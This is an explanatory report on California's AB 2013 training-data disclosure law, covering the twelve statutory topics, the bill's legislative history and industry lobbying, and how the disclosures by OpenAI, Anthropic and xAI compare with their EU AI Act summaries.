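# California's AB 2013: the law on disclosing the data used to train generative AI

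## What does AB 2013 require, and of whom?

AB 2013 is a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and the requirement took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), added two sections to the state's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines the law's terms, and section 3111 sets out the requirement. Neither section limits what a developer may train on. A company that trained a model on pirated novels would satisfy AB 2013 by posting an accurate summary, even if the training infringed copyright.

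Training data is the set of examples, such as web pages, books, photographs and recordings, that a model learns from. During training, software runs through a huge number of these examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model captures the patterns in them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, contrasted Netflix, which recommends shows using a model trained on its users' viewing habits, with ChatGPT, which writes paragraphs using a model trained on much of the text on the internet. A model's abilities and errors depend heavily on its training data.

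Training examples can also cause problems. The committee's staff cited a Stanford study that found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images scraped from the web. They also cited New York Times reporting that managers at Meta had discussed gathering copyrighted works even at the risk of lawsuits. And they wrote that nobody could cleanly remove an item from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, because each item influences all of the model's connections. Users of the finished product can't see any of this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), said the lack of information about training data was hampering work on bias, false outputs, privacy and copyright.

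### Who counts as a developer

The duty covers only generative AI. Section 3110 defines this as AI that can produce "derived synthetic content", such as text, images, video and audio, that imitates the structure and characteristics of its training data. The definition clearly includes chatbots and image generators, but not a model that only scores loan applications. *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024), by the law firm Pillsbury, lists some less obvious candidates, including shopping assistants and virtual try-on features.

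AB 2013 defines a developer as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies an AI system or service for "members of the public" to use. The disclosure duty applies whether or not users pay.

Two groups fall outside "members of the public". One is affiliates. For that word the Legislature borrowed a definition from a section on the confidentiality of tax returns, which FindLaw reproduces: an affiliate is an entity that controls another, is under its control, or shares a common owner with it. So a company that builds a writing tool for its own subsidiaries owes nothing. The other group is a hospital's medical staff, which seems to take out a note-writing tool for hospital doctors even where an outside vendor builds it. (The June 2024 version of the bill had "a third party" in this definition. The phrase is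 gone from the final text, and the exception attaches to "members of the public".)

Purely internal tools are probably outside the law too, since a firm's own employees are not the public in any ordinary sense. Some cases are less clear, though. In *Scouting the battlefield*, the litigator Jason Haas (2025) gave the example of an insurer that uses a generative model to summarise a long claim file and then decides the claim from the summary. The customer never interacts with the model but is affected by the decision. Haas expected that courts would have to decide whether the public "uses" such a system.

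A company can also become a developer by substantially modifying someone else's system. A substantial modification is any update, such as a new version, that "materially changes" what the system does or how well it does it. An update that comes from retraining the model can count, and so can one that comes from fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller body of data to suit it to a particular job). Section 3110 defines "training" to include testing and validating, so a set of questions that a developer uses only to check how well its model performs counts as training data.

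### The twelve topics

The developer must post documentation on its own website, and the documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Section 3111 lists twelve topics for that summary:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets. This means where the material came from, or whose it is. Because the word is "or", a developer can arguably name the website it copied without naming the people who own what was on it.
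2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose: why this material suits this product, as recorded speech suits a voice assistant.
3. The number of data points, meaning how much material there is.
4. The types of data points. Where people have attached labels to the examples ("spam", "cat"), the developer describes the kinds of labels; where they have not, it describes the general character of the data.
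5. Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or whether all of it is in the public domain, free for anyone to use.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether the datasets include personal information, as California's consumer privacy law defines it.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information: facts about groups of consumers from which nobody can pick out an individual or household.
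9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. Deleting duplicates and filtering out obscene images would both count.
10. The period over which the data were collected, with a notice if collection is still going on.
11. The dates on which the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the system used, or still uses, synthetic data generation, a process that starts from real "seed" data and produces artificial data with some of the same statistical features.

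Many of these disclosures can be brief. On intellectual property, purchase or licence, personal information and aggregate consumer information, the statutory word is "whether", so a bare yes or no arguably suffices. The same is true of synthetic data, though the developer may also explain why it needed such data. The developer must also say whether it cleaned the data and, if so, for what purpose. The statute expressly allows approximation only for the number of data points. The developer may give that number in general ranges, and may estimate it where a dataset keeps changing. The developer must identify sources in some form and give dates for the two date topics. Only the purpose of the datasets and the types of data points require a substantive description.

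The personal-information topic borrows its definition from Section 1798.140 of the Civil Code. As reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, that section covers information that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer (defined as a California resident) or household. It excludes "publicly available" information, including anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. A developer that trained on millions of public blog posts full of names and life stories could therefore argue that its data includes no personal information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) would have narrowed that exclusion, but a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026.

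### Dates and exemptions

The law covers generative AI systems, and substantial modifications of them, released on or after 1 January 2022. It therefore covers a major 2023 update to a system released in 2021, but not the original release. Developers of covered systems that were already available had to post the required documentation by 1 January 2026. After that date, a developer must post it before each new release to Californians and before each new substantial modification. The text has no rule for a system that its developer released in 2023 and withdrew in 2024.

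Section 3111 exempts three kinds of system:

- Systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. The privacy law's definition of that phrase takes in detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and protecting people's physical safety.
- Systems whose sole purpose is the operation of aircraft in the national airspace.
- Systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity.

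"Sole" is a strict word. A general chatbot that also happens to catch phishing emails gets no exemption.

AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies, whether measured by revenue, number of users or computing power, and none for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that companies well beyond OpenAI, Google and Meta should check whether the law applies to them. The law also applies regardless of a system's risk. As *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, by the law firm Jones Day, notes, Colorado and the European Union aimed their main AI laws at high-risk systems, whereas AB 2013 applies to a recipe generator as much as to a medical chatbot.

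### A hypothetical example

Suppose a firm downloads another company's open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on 40,000 customer-support transcripts that it has licensed from a call-centre operator, and offers the resulting chatbot to Californians in March 2026. (The firm and all its details are invented.)

The chatbot is generative AI because it generates text. The firm is a developer if its fine-tuning materially changed how the model performs, and presumably it did, since that is the purpose of fine-tuning. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024), a guide from another law firm, also says that fine-tuning a third party's model can trigger the duty. Even if the change were slight, the firm would arguably still be a developer because it "produced" a service for the public. No exemption applies, so the firm must post its documentation on its website before the March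 launch.

The firm can easily document the transcripts. It names the call-centre operator as the source and explains that the transcripts teach the model to handle support requests. It can give the number of transcripts as 40,000 or as a range. If the operator tagged each conversation "refund" or "delivery", the firm describes those labels. It states that it licensed the data and, if the data include copyrighted material, it states that too. It gives the months when the operator recorded the conversations and the date fine-tuning began. If it held back 2,000 of the transcripts to test the chatbot, it also describes those in the summary.

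If the firm trained on raw transcripts, the answer to the question about personal information is yes, because they will contain names, email addresses and order numbers. If the firm removed those details before training, well enough to meet the privacy law's standard for deidentified data, the answer is no, and the firm reports the removal under cleaning. The result still isn't aggregate consumer information, because the definition excludes individual records that have only been deidentified.

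Does the firm also have to describe the data used to train the original model? The model's maker may have trained it on trillions of words, far more than the 40,000 transcripts contain, and the firm may know almost nothing about that data.

The opening sentence of section 3111 suggests that the firm need not document the original training data. It requires documentation of "the data used by the developer to train" the system, and the developer here is the firm, which used only the transcripts. The definition of training likewise refers to testing, validating or fine-tuning "by the developer". But the next line requires a summary of the datasets "used in the development of" the system, without the words "by the developer". The system that Californians use is the whole chatbot, and its development plainly included the original training. Haas noticed this mismatch, though he was thinking mainly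 of datasets that went into earlier versions of a model but not the final one.

The narrow reading fits the grammar better, since the summary is one item within documentation about data the developer itself used. It also spares the developer a task it may be unable to perform. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013* (2025), an earlier alert from the same firm, warned that checking licences or looking for personal information may be infeasible in practice for those who build on pretrained models, particularly open-source ones. Mintz (2026), another law firm, found it unclear whether a developer has any separate duty to verify where third-party data came from. But the narrow reading produces an odd public document, which describes only the small final stage of the chatbot's training and leaves out nearly everything else. Haas expected the legislative record to incline most courts towards more disclosure.

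The gap may matter less if the original company has posted its own summary, as it must if it released the model to Californians in 2022 or later. The firm could then name the model and link to that page. However, the law has no provision for such a link, or for a model whose maker never posted a summary.

If the firm later retrains the chatbot on another 10,000 transcripts and this materially changes the chatbot's performance, the firm must post its disclosure again before releasing the update. The firm has to decide for itself how large a change is "material", at least until a court rules on the question.

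### What the text leaves undefined

Section 3110 defines six terms, but not "high-level summary." Goodwin found that no official guidance had clarified the term as of January 2026. One paragraph covering everything a developer ever used might qualify, or the developer might need to describe each dataset separately. Haas gave the example of a developer that bought several datasets through a broker, where a collective summary could name the broker and reveal nothing about what the broker supplied. The law's list of topics refers to "the datasets" in the plural throughout, which supports allowing a collective summary, but Haas thought a single collective summary was arguably contrary to both the text and the purpose of the law.

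The law doesn't define "dataset" either. A developer could treat everything its web crawler collected as one dataset, or treat each website as a separate dataset. The lack of a definition for "data point" is a bigger problem, because the law requires a count of them. A million web pages of a thousand words each are a million data points if the unit is the page and a billion if it is the word. Two developers with identical data could in good faith post figures that differ by a factor of a thousand, and a reader would learn nothing from comparing them. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has argued in court that the law is unconstitutionally vague.

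The list of twelve is also open-ended. The law uses the phrase "including, but not limited to" for the contents of both the documentation and the summary within it, which Haas saw as an opening for plaintiffs to claim that a developer should have disclosed more. The Legislature has since amended section 3111 once, without settling any of this. The current wording, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, differs from the original only in dropping a stray "be". The amendment was part of the yearly maintenance bill, which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Maintenance of the codes* (2025), may contain only nonsubstantive changes.

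AB 2013 does not mention trade secrets. Pillsbury observed that the law neither lets developers leave them out of their disclosures nor overrides the protection that other California law gives them.

AB 2013 sets no penalties, names no regulator and creates no procedure for complaints. It differs in this from some other state AI laws, as the law firm Davis+Gilbert pointed out in its *AI Legal Updates* (2026). Anyone who wants to enforce it has to rely on another statute, most likely the Unfair Competition Law, California's general law against unlawful business practices.

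## How did lawmakers and industry shape the bill?

When Irwin introduced AB 2013 on 31 January 2024, it was a short bill about every kind of AI. The text that Newsom signed eight months later covers only generative AI. It lists more topics than the original did, but a developer can deal with most of them in much less detail. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), a page that collects the bill's versions, analyses and roll calls, shows how the text changed:

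| Version | Systems covered | What the developer had to post | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | All AI | A description of each dataset on five points, and whether the system used synthetic data | |
| 22 April | All AI except security systems | A description of each dataset on eleven points, and the same disclosure on synthetic data | Posting before every new release, not just once; testing, validating and fine-tuning count as training |
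| 2 May | The same, under a new definition of AI | A high-level summary of the datasets, on the same points | |
| 17 June | Aircraft and federal defence systems also exempt | Amounts may be in ranges; no date of last use; the words "by the developer" added | Lighter duty for systems released before 2025; affiliates and hospital medical staff no longer count as users |
| 19 August | Generative AI released since 1 January 2022 | General "types" of data instead of definitions and sample values; "whether" the developer cleaned the data, instead of a description | No lighter duty for pre-2025 systems; a definition of substantial modification |

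The August text became law unchanged.

### From five points to eleven

The January version of AB 2013 would have required developers to disclose each dataset's source or owner, a definition of each category of data in it, the period of collection, the dates of first and last use, and whether they had bought the dataset, licensed it or taken it from the public domain. It would not have required them to disclose anything about personal information.

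On 9 April BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Adobe and Salesforce, wrote to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee. BSA objected that a bill about all AI would apply to spell checkers and translation apps, and to companies in health care, finance and retail. It said that a company that retrained somebody else's model might not have information about the original data. It also argued that describing every dataset would be a heavy burden, could expose trade secrets, and might lead companies to train and test their systems on less data. BSA added that consumers would get very long documents of little use to them, since the source and date of a dataset don't show how a system affects anyone.

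BSA wanted the Legislature to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead, meaning those that help decide whether someone gets an important service or benefit. Companies that build or use AI for these decisions would have to assess its effects and run programmes to manage the risks. These requirements would probably help a loan applicant more than a list of datasets would, but they wouldn't help a novelist find out whether a developer had trained on her books.

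Irwin's amendments of 22 April instead more than doubled the list of required disclosures, adding the purpose of each dataset, the number of data points, copyright, personal information, aggregate consumer information and a description of any cleaning. Developers would also have had to give sample values from each dataset and, if they had merged datasets, make the disclosures for each original one. The amendments gave industry one exemption, for systems whose sole purpose is security.

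### The committee hearing of 30 April

The expanded bill went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection eight days later. The committee had eleven members, including Irwin, and received 22 AI bills that year, according to its *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*. A CalMatters profile described Irwin as a former tech insider and an occasional champion of tech companies, according to the Transparency Coalition's summary, *California Legislature’s top expert on tech is taking on the industry*.

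The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the bill as consumer protection in their analysis. They wrote that Californians had no way to learn which data had gone into which product, so they could not make informed choices when they bought AI tools for a business or handed over sensitive information in return for a service. Irwin argued in her own statement that consumer confidence in AI had not kept up with the industry's adoption of it, and that people could use the documentation to decide whether to trust a system, compare it with competitors, or work around its weaknesses.

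The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), writing for a coalition of industry groups, doubted that the documentation would help consumers choose between AI products. It pointed out that a model trained on certain data will not necessarily perform as needed in a particular use. The staff answered four of the coalition's other objections but not this one. It is a serious objection to the consumer rationale, because a shopper choosing between two chatbots would learn more from trying them than from reading that both trained on web pages. The objection is weaker against other uses of the documentation, such as finding out whether a developer used personal information.

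The staff gave unusual attention to synthetic data, which had been in the bill since January, and listed three reasons it mattered. Artificial data may miss the complexity of real data, so that a model does well in tests but badly in use. It can also introduce bias. Finally, a model that trains on its own output can fall into "model collapse", in which errors build up from one generation to the next. The staff borrowed an example from Scientific American in which a model answers a prompt about historical English architecture, its output trains a second model, and so on, until the tenth produces gibberish about jackrabbits.

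The committee proposed two amendments, and Irwin accepted both. One replaced the bill's definition of AI, which had covered machine-based systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", with the definition the committee was using in its other AI bills. The new definition covers systems that vary in their autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs. The change did little to narrow the bill, because a model that scores loan applications also infers an output from its input.

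The other, more important amendment replaced "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets" and changed "dataset" to "datasets" in the rest of the list. The staff reasoned that the answers might not be proprietary individually, but that a competitor who had all of them for every dataset might work out exactly what a developer had trained on.

Suppose a developer trains on a licensed news archive, a crawl of the web and a collection of recorded phone calls. Under the April text, it would publish three descriptions, each with a source, a size and dates, and a rival could see how much of each went into the model. Under the May text, it could arguably list the three sources together and give one total, so a rival couldn't see the proportions.

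This is the best available evidence of what "high-level summary" means, since no version of the bill defined the phrase. It favours the single collective summary that Haas thought arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose. But the staff's explanation only indicates how much detail is too much and doesn't suggest a minimum.

At the brief hearing, CalChamber's Ronak Daylami thanked the committee for the high-level summary and said it would do much to resolve the coalition's worries about trade secrets (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). She still wanted more amendments, arguing that the choice of datasets is itself proprietary because it reflects a company's expertise and judgement.

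Rob Eleveld disagreed. He had run software companies and co-founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of training data. In his experience, most of a company's secrets lie in how it processes and organises its data, and the bill required only an outline of the data used. He added that AI companies were already announcing some of their sources when it suited them, citing as his most recent example a licensing deal between the Financial Times and OpenAI.

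Both could be right. The fact that a developer crawled the web is hardly a secret, but the mix of sources it chose after months of experiments might be. The amended bill let developers keep that mix private.

The committee passed the bill 8–1, with Diane Dixon voting no. Joe Patterson, the vice-chair, said that he had worried about trade secrets and that the amendments were heading in the right direction, but he did not vote.

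### The industry's four objections

CalChamber's coalition took an "oppose unless amended" position, and the staff sorted the arguments in its letter into four claims. Later amendments addressed some of them.

The coalition wanted the bill to define training more clearly and to cover only high-risk AI. The staff partly agreed about the definition and suggested narrowing it to exposing an AI to data in order to change how it turns inputs into outputs. They also suggested moving testing and validating elsewhere in the bill and adding a definition of fine-tuning. Irwin adopted none of these suggestions. The staff did not respond to the request about high-risk AI.

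TechNet, another trade group in the coalition, pressed the point in the Senate. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in June, the coalition wrote that disclosures about low-risk AI would burden businesses for little or no public benefit, and that the definition of AI arguably covered even simple statistical models. The coalition asked for wording about "varying levels of autonomy", though the bill had already contained nearly that wording since 2 May.

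The August amendments narrowed the bill to generative AI, not to high-risk AI as the industry had proposed. The amended bill covers a recipe generator but not a model that scores loan applications, whereas a limit to high-risk AI would have covered only the loan model.

Second, the coalition claimed that the definition of "developer" was overbroad and vague. The staff replied that it was "broad, but not vague", and that anyone who produces an AI system, or substantially modifies one through training, must provide information about "the datasets they used". On the staff's reading, the hypothetical firm that fine-tunes another company's chatbot is a developer, but it only has to describe its own transcripts.

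The June amendments also suggest that the mismatch in the final law is more likely a leftover from the first draft than a deliberate demand for the original model's data. They inserted "by the developer" into the opening sentence of section 3111 and into the definition of training, which is close to what BSA had requested in April. They did not change the next line of section 3111, about datasets "used in the development of" the system, which had been in the bill since January.

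The record on fine-tuning became less clear in August. That month's amendments defined substantial modification to include the results of fine-tuning, which seems to settle that a firm can become a developer by fine-tuning a system. But staff wrote in the floor analysis for the Assembly's final vote, which CalMatters reproduces, that the Senate had limited the duty to "the original developers" of a system, even if a third party later fine-tunes it. Perhaps they meant only that the original developer need not describe what others add. A firm that only fine-tunes systems could cite the sentence in its defence, but that reading would conflict with the plain wording of the definition.

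The coalition also wanted the bill to exempt existing systems. Daylami told the committee that a business could not comply if it had not kept the necessary records when it built a system years before. The staff saw no reason for a broad exemption, since people were already using these products. But they conceded that some developers might have no record of when they first and last used a dataset, and suggested a narrow exemption for those dates.

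The June version went further than the staff had suggested. For any system available before 2025, the developer could rely on information "reasonably available" to it, and if it found nothing it could post a description of how it had searched. The June version also dropped the date of last use. (The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version still lists it, but the August amendments don't strike it out, so it must already have gone.)

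In August the Legislature replaced the lighter duty with a cut-off of January 2022. This exempted systems released earlier, but those released from 2022 to 2024, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT (November 2022), lost the allowance for missing records. A company that had built a model in 2023 and kept poor records was therefore worse off than under the June version.

The fourth claim was that the bill should expressly rule out private lawsuits. The staff answered that bills don't usually list the actions they don't authorise, and that enforcement would probably come through the Unfair Competition Law. No later version changed this. Naming no regulator may also have helped the bill. The bill gave no agency any work, the Legislature classed it as having no fiscal effect, and it never went before an appropriations committee. A related bill, AB 3204, would have had the state's privacy agency register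 companies that train AI on personal information, and it died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

Much of this opposition concerned trade secrets. Lawmakers reduced the detail required in the disclosures but did not add a trade secret exemption. They removed the requirements to provide sample values and to make separate disclosures for merged datasets. Developers also no longer had to describe how they cleaned the data, only whether they had done so and for what purpose. That last change removed much of the information about processing, which Eleveld had said contained most of the trade secrets. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that opposed the bill outright, was still warning in August that the disclosures could reveal business strategies. It had also complained since April that the phrase "but not be limited to", which remained in the bill through every amendment, left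 companies unsure what else they had to disclose.

The list of opponents shrank all the same. In June it had eleven names, five of them associations of banks, insurers and land-title companies. By 20 August, the day after the bill stopped covering predictive AI, three remained: Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. None of the departing groups gave a reason in the analyses, but the timing suggests that the breadth of the bill had been the main problem for them. (The text of the 20 August analysis still calls CalChamber an opponent, although its list does not.)

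### What the supporters wanted

Supporters wanted the bill for different reasons. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists, called the industry's way of acquiring data "unscrupulous, opaque and predatory" and saw disclosure as a first step towards protection. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted to expose data that companies had collected illegally or unethically. It cited Clearview AI, which built a database of almost 20 billion images by scraping social media sites whose policies forbade it. The group argued that the law on training data was unsettled and that lawmakers would need to know what companies were doing before they could decide what to forbid.

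The Transparency Coalition's founders testified in support of the bill and suggested ways to strengthen and clarify it, the group reports in *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. One of them, Jai Jaisimha, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people know more about the contents of a pack of gum than about AI models, according to the group's *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*.

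The California Labor Federation had the most to lose from the August amendments, which limited the bill to generative AI. It had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that employers use AI systems to decide whom to hire and how to rate workers, and that the public had a right to know what data those systems were trained on. Many such systems are predictive rather than generative, so the amended bill no longer covered them. The federation remained on the list of supporters, and the August analysis still quoted it praising a bill about AI that "makes predictions, recommendations, or decisions".

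Oakland Privacy also identified a problem that nobody fixed, telling the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the right format for the disclosures depended on who would read them. Engineers and scientists could use highly technical documents, but if the disclosures were for ordinary, reasonably tech-savvy people, the bill would have to prescribe a format. Otherwise, companies might publish something "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer".

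Irwin's statement was clearly aimed at ordinary consumers, but no version of the bill prescribed a format. Later amendments removed the most technical material, such as sample values, which reduced the danger Oakland Privacy had described. Still, without a common format or unit of measurement, consumers would struggle to compare competing systems, one of the uses Irwin had promised.

### The votes and the signing

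The Assembly first passed the bill on 20 May by 56 votes to 8, with Dixon and Patterson among those voting no. Tech Policy Press' *California Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024) gives the vote as 52 to 8, but the official roll call lists 56 members in favour.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–1 on 25 June, with Senator Niello opposed. After the August amendments, nobody in either house voted against it. Plural Policy's *AB 2013* (2024) records a Senate vote of 38–0 on 26 August, though the Assembly's final analysis lists 39 senators in favour. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 75–0 on 27 August, after suspending a rule that would have made it wait until the 28th.

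The bill reached Newsom on 5 September, and he signed it on 28 September. The official history gives no reason for his approval. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* (2024), a law firm's note from that October, counts it among 17 AI bills he signed within 30 days. In the same period he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

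## What have developers published, and has anyone enforced the law?

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a web page of five short paragraphs that covers all of the company's systems together. OpenAI lists its sources as publicly available data, data it gets through partnerships, information from users and from its own human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. It puts the total at "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual material. (A token is a small chunk of data, such as a word or part of a word.)

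A few of OpenAI's answers are definite. It says it started collecting data in about 2018, is still collecting it, and first used its datasets in 2021. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 by 2020, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to systems that AB 2013 covers. Other answers are vaguer. The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted material, and OpenAI says its datasets include data that "may be protected by copyright". It doesn't mention trademarks or patents.

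Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a longer document covering the required topics one by one. The table compares the two disclosures on eight of the twelve topics. The Anthropic entries draw on Goodwin's comparison of the two and on a critical post by Tyler Johnston, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* "Specific" means the answer settles the question or gives a checkable fact, and "general" means it would fit almost any large developer.

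| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | General: public data, partners, users, human trainers | General: public web pages gathered by a crawler, outside suppliers, labelling services, users who opted in |
| Size | General: "trillions of tokens" | General: "billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | General: "may" include protected data; some is in the public domain | General: "may" include protected data; some is in the public domain |
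| Personal information | General: some data "may" include it | General: "incidentally" present in web data |
| Purchase or licence | General: partnerships | General: "commercial arrangements" |
| Collection dates | Specific: since about 2018, continuing | General: varies by model for web data; continuing for the rest |
| First use | Specific: 2021 | None |
| Synthetic data | Specific: yes | Specific: yes |

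Neither company names a dataset. Goodwin expected that other developers, having waited to see what the big companies would do, would model their disclosures on these two. xAI has also posted a disclosure, although it is suing to block the law. Its disclosure, too, lists broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Johnston found xAI's and OpenAI's disclosures about as vague as Anthropic's, and thought Anthropic's might be the best of the three. The writing-assistant company QuillBot wrote its page, *AI Models and Training Data*, as questions and answers.

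A developer must post documentation before each new release, but it's hard to tell whether developers have updated these documents for their 2026 models. OpenAI's page doesn't distinguish between models, so it could read the same before and after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic refers readers to each model's technical report, or "system card", for the dates of its web data. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and found no collection period.

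Johnston thought that Anthropic's document met neither the law's minimum requirements nor its spirit. He ran it through an AI-text detector, which classed all of it as machine-written, but his more important complaints were about the content. "Billions of tokens" seemed far too low to him, since Meta had trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. He also noted that the document didn't mention the books Anthropic had bought and scanned on a large scale, or the pirated ones it had downloaded. Anthropic could reply that the law only requires a high-level summary. No court or agency has said how much detail is enough, so it is unclear which of them is right.

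### What a prescribed format adds

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, but they must use a template from the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filled it in, so readers can compare each company's disclosures under the two laws. The EU entries below come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and from Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

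| | In California | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: size | "Trillions of tokens" in all | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| OpenAI: web sources | "Publicly available data" | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and its own crawler, GPTBot |
| OpenAI: collection | Since about 2018 | About March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled data |
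| OpenAI: synthetic data | Yes | Yes, made with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models |
| Anthropic: size | "Billions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images |
| Anthropic: collection | Varies by model for web data | March 2024 to July 2026 for crawled data |
| Anthropic: books | No mention of scanned books | "Acquired physical texts" |

The California documents cover many models and the EU ones a single model each, so the figures needn't match. Still, both companies disclosed more on the EU form, which has fixed units and a separate box for each kind of source. Anthropic reported physical texts in the last box, which is for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. These are presumably the scanned books that Johnston said were missing from the California version. He also suspected that Anthropic had left audio out of its California disclosure, because Claude has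 a voice mode. In its EU summary, which covers only Opus 5, Anthropic reports no audio in the training data.

OpenAI said in its California disclosure that it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its European one that its crawled data goes back to 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may include pages that somebody else gathered, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

The EU rules also settle some points that AB 2013 leaves open. A company that significantly modifies another company's model reports only the data it used for the modification, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Under that rule, the call-centre chatbot firm would not have to describe the original model's data. A provider that keeps training a model after release must update its summary every six months, or sooner after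 a material change.

Companies can also give vague answers when they fill in a form. Developers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI listed categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". Anthropic gave similar categories and added that .com, .org and .net addresses were included. OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than yes or no when asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, and described its partnerships.

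The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found the same problem across the industry. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most cited Common Crawl without giving the version. Google had covered whole families of models in single documents. The group's running scoreboard, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives these grades:

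| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Meta's Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | D | F |
| Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus | A | A+ |

The last row shows that developers can give detailed answers on the form if they want to. Oakland Privacy was right to warn California lawmakers about the lack of a format, but a format alone would have solved only part of the problem.

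### What an illustrator can find out

Suppose an illustrator put her drawings on her own website in 2019 and wants to know whether OpenAI trained on them. The California page shows that OpenAI trains on images and on publicly available data, that some of its data may be under copyright, and that it was already collecting data when she posted her work. OpenAI could therefore have used her drawings, but she can't learn from the page whether it copied her site, whether a filter later removed the drawings, or which models trained on them.

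The EU summary gives her a little more information she can use. She can search her website's logs for visits by GPTBot, and she can add an instruction not to crawl the site, which OpenAI says GPTBot is designed to respect. But a visit in the logs wouldn't prove that OpenAI trained on the drawings, and the absence of one wouldn't prove that it didn't, since OpenAI could have got them from another site or from somebody else's collection of images. Blocking the crawler now also wouldn't affect copies it has already made.

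An artist can't rule out that a model was trained on her work by testing it, because a model can memorise a work without reproducing it on request. She needs a service that tells her whether a drawing she submits was in the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "membership access" and notes that no current policy requires it. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) studied 40 laws, rulings and policy documents, mainly from the EU and the United States, and found that none creates a general duty to inform authors, through an acknowledgement, that their works were used. The EU's AI Office can verify that a company has filled in the training-data template correctly but not whether the company used a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data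 provenance*.

OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told a California legislative panel in December 2025 that lawmakers shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. He pointed to the company's growing collaboration with copyright holders, such as its contract with the Associated Press (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency*, 2025), but a freelance illustrator is unlikely to have such a contract.

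### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues at Stanford University use AB 2013 as one of their main examples of how laws on training data go wrong. They describe three fallacies, each a gap between what lawmakers hope for and what they get.

The illustrator's problem is an example of the "specification gap", the difference between a law's goals and the disclosures it requires. Shen and colleagues distinguish describing data from giving people access to it. AB 2013 requires only a description, which can tell a user whether a company trains on personal information but doesn't let a creator check for her own work. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the population would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even then, Shen and colleagues point out, a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can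 correct for skewed data during training, for example by giving more weight to under-represented examples.

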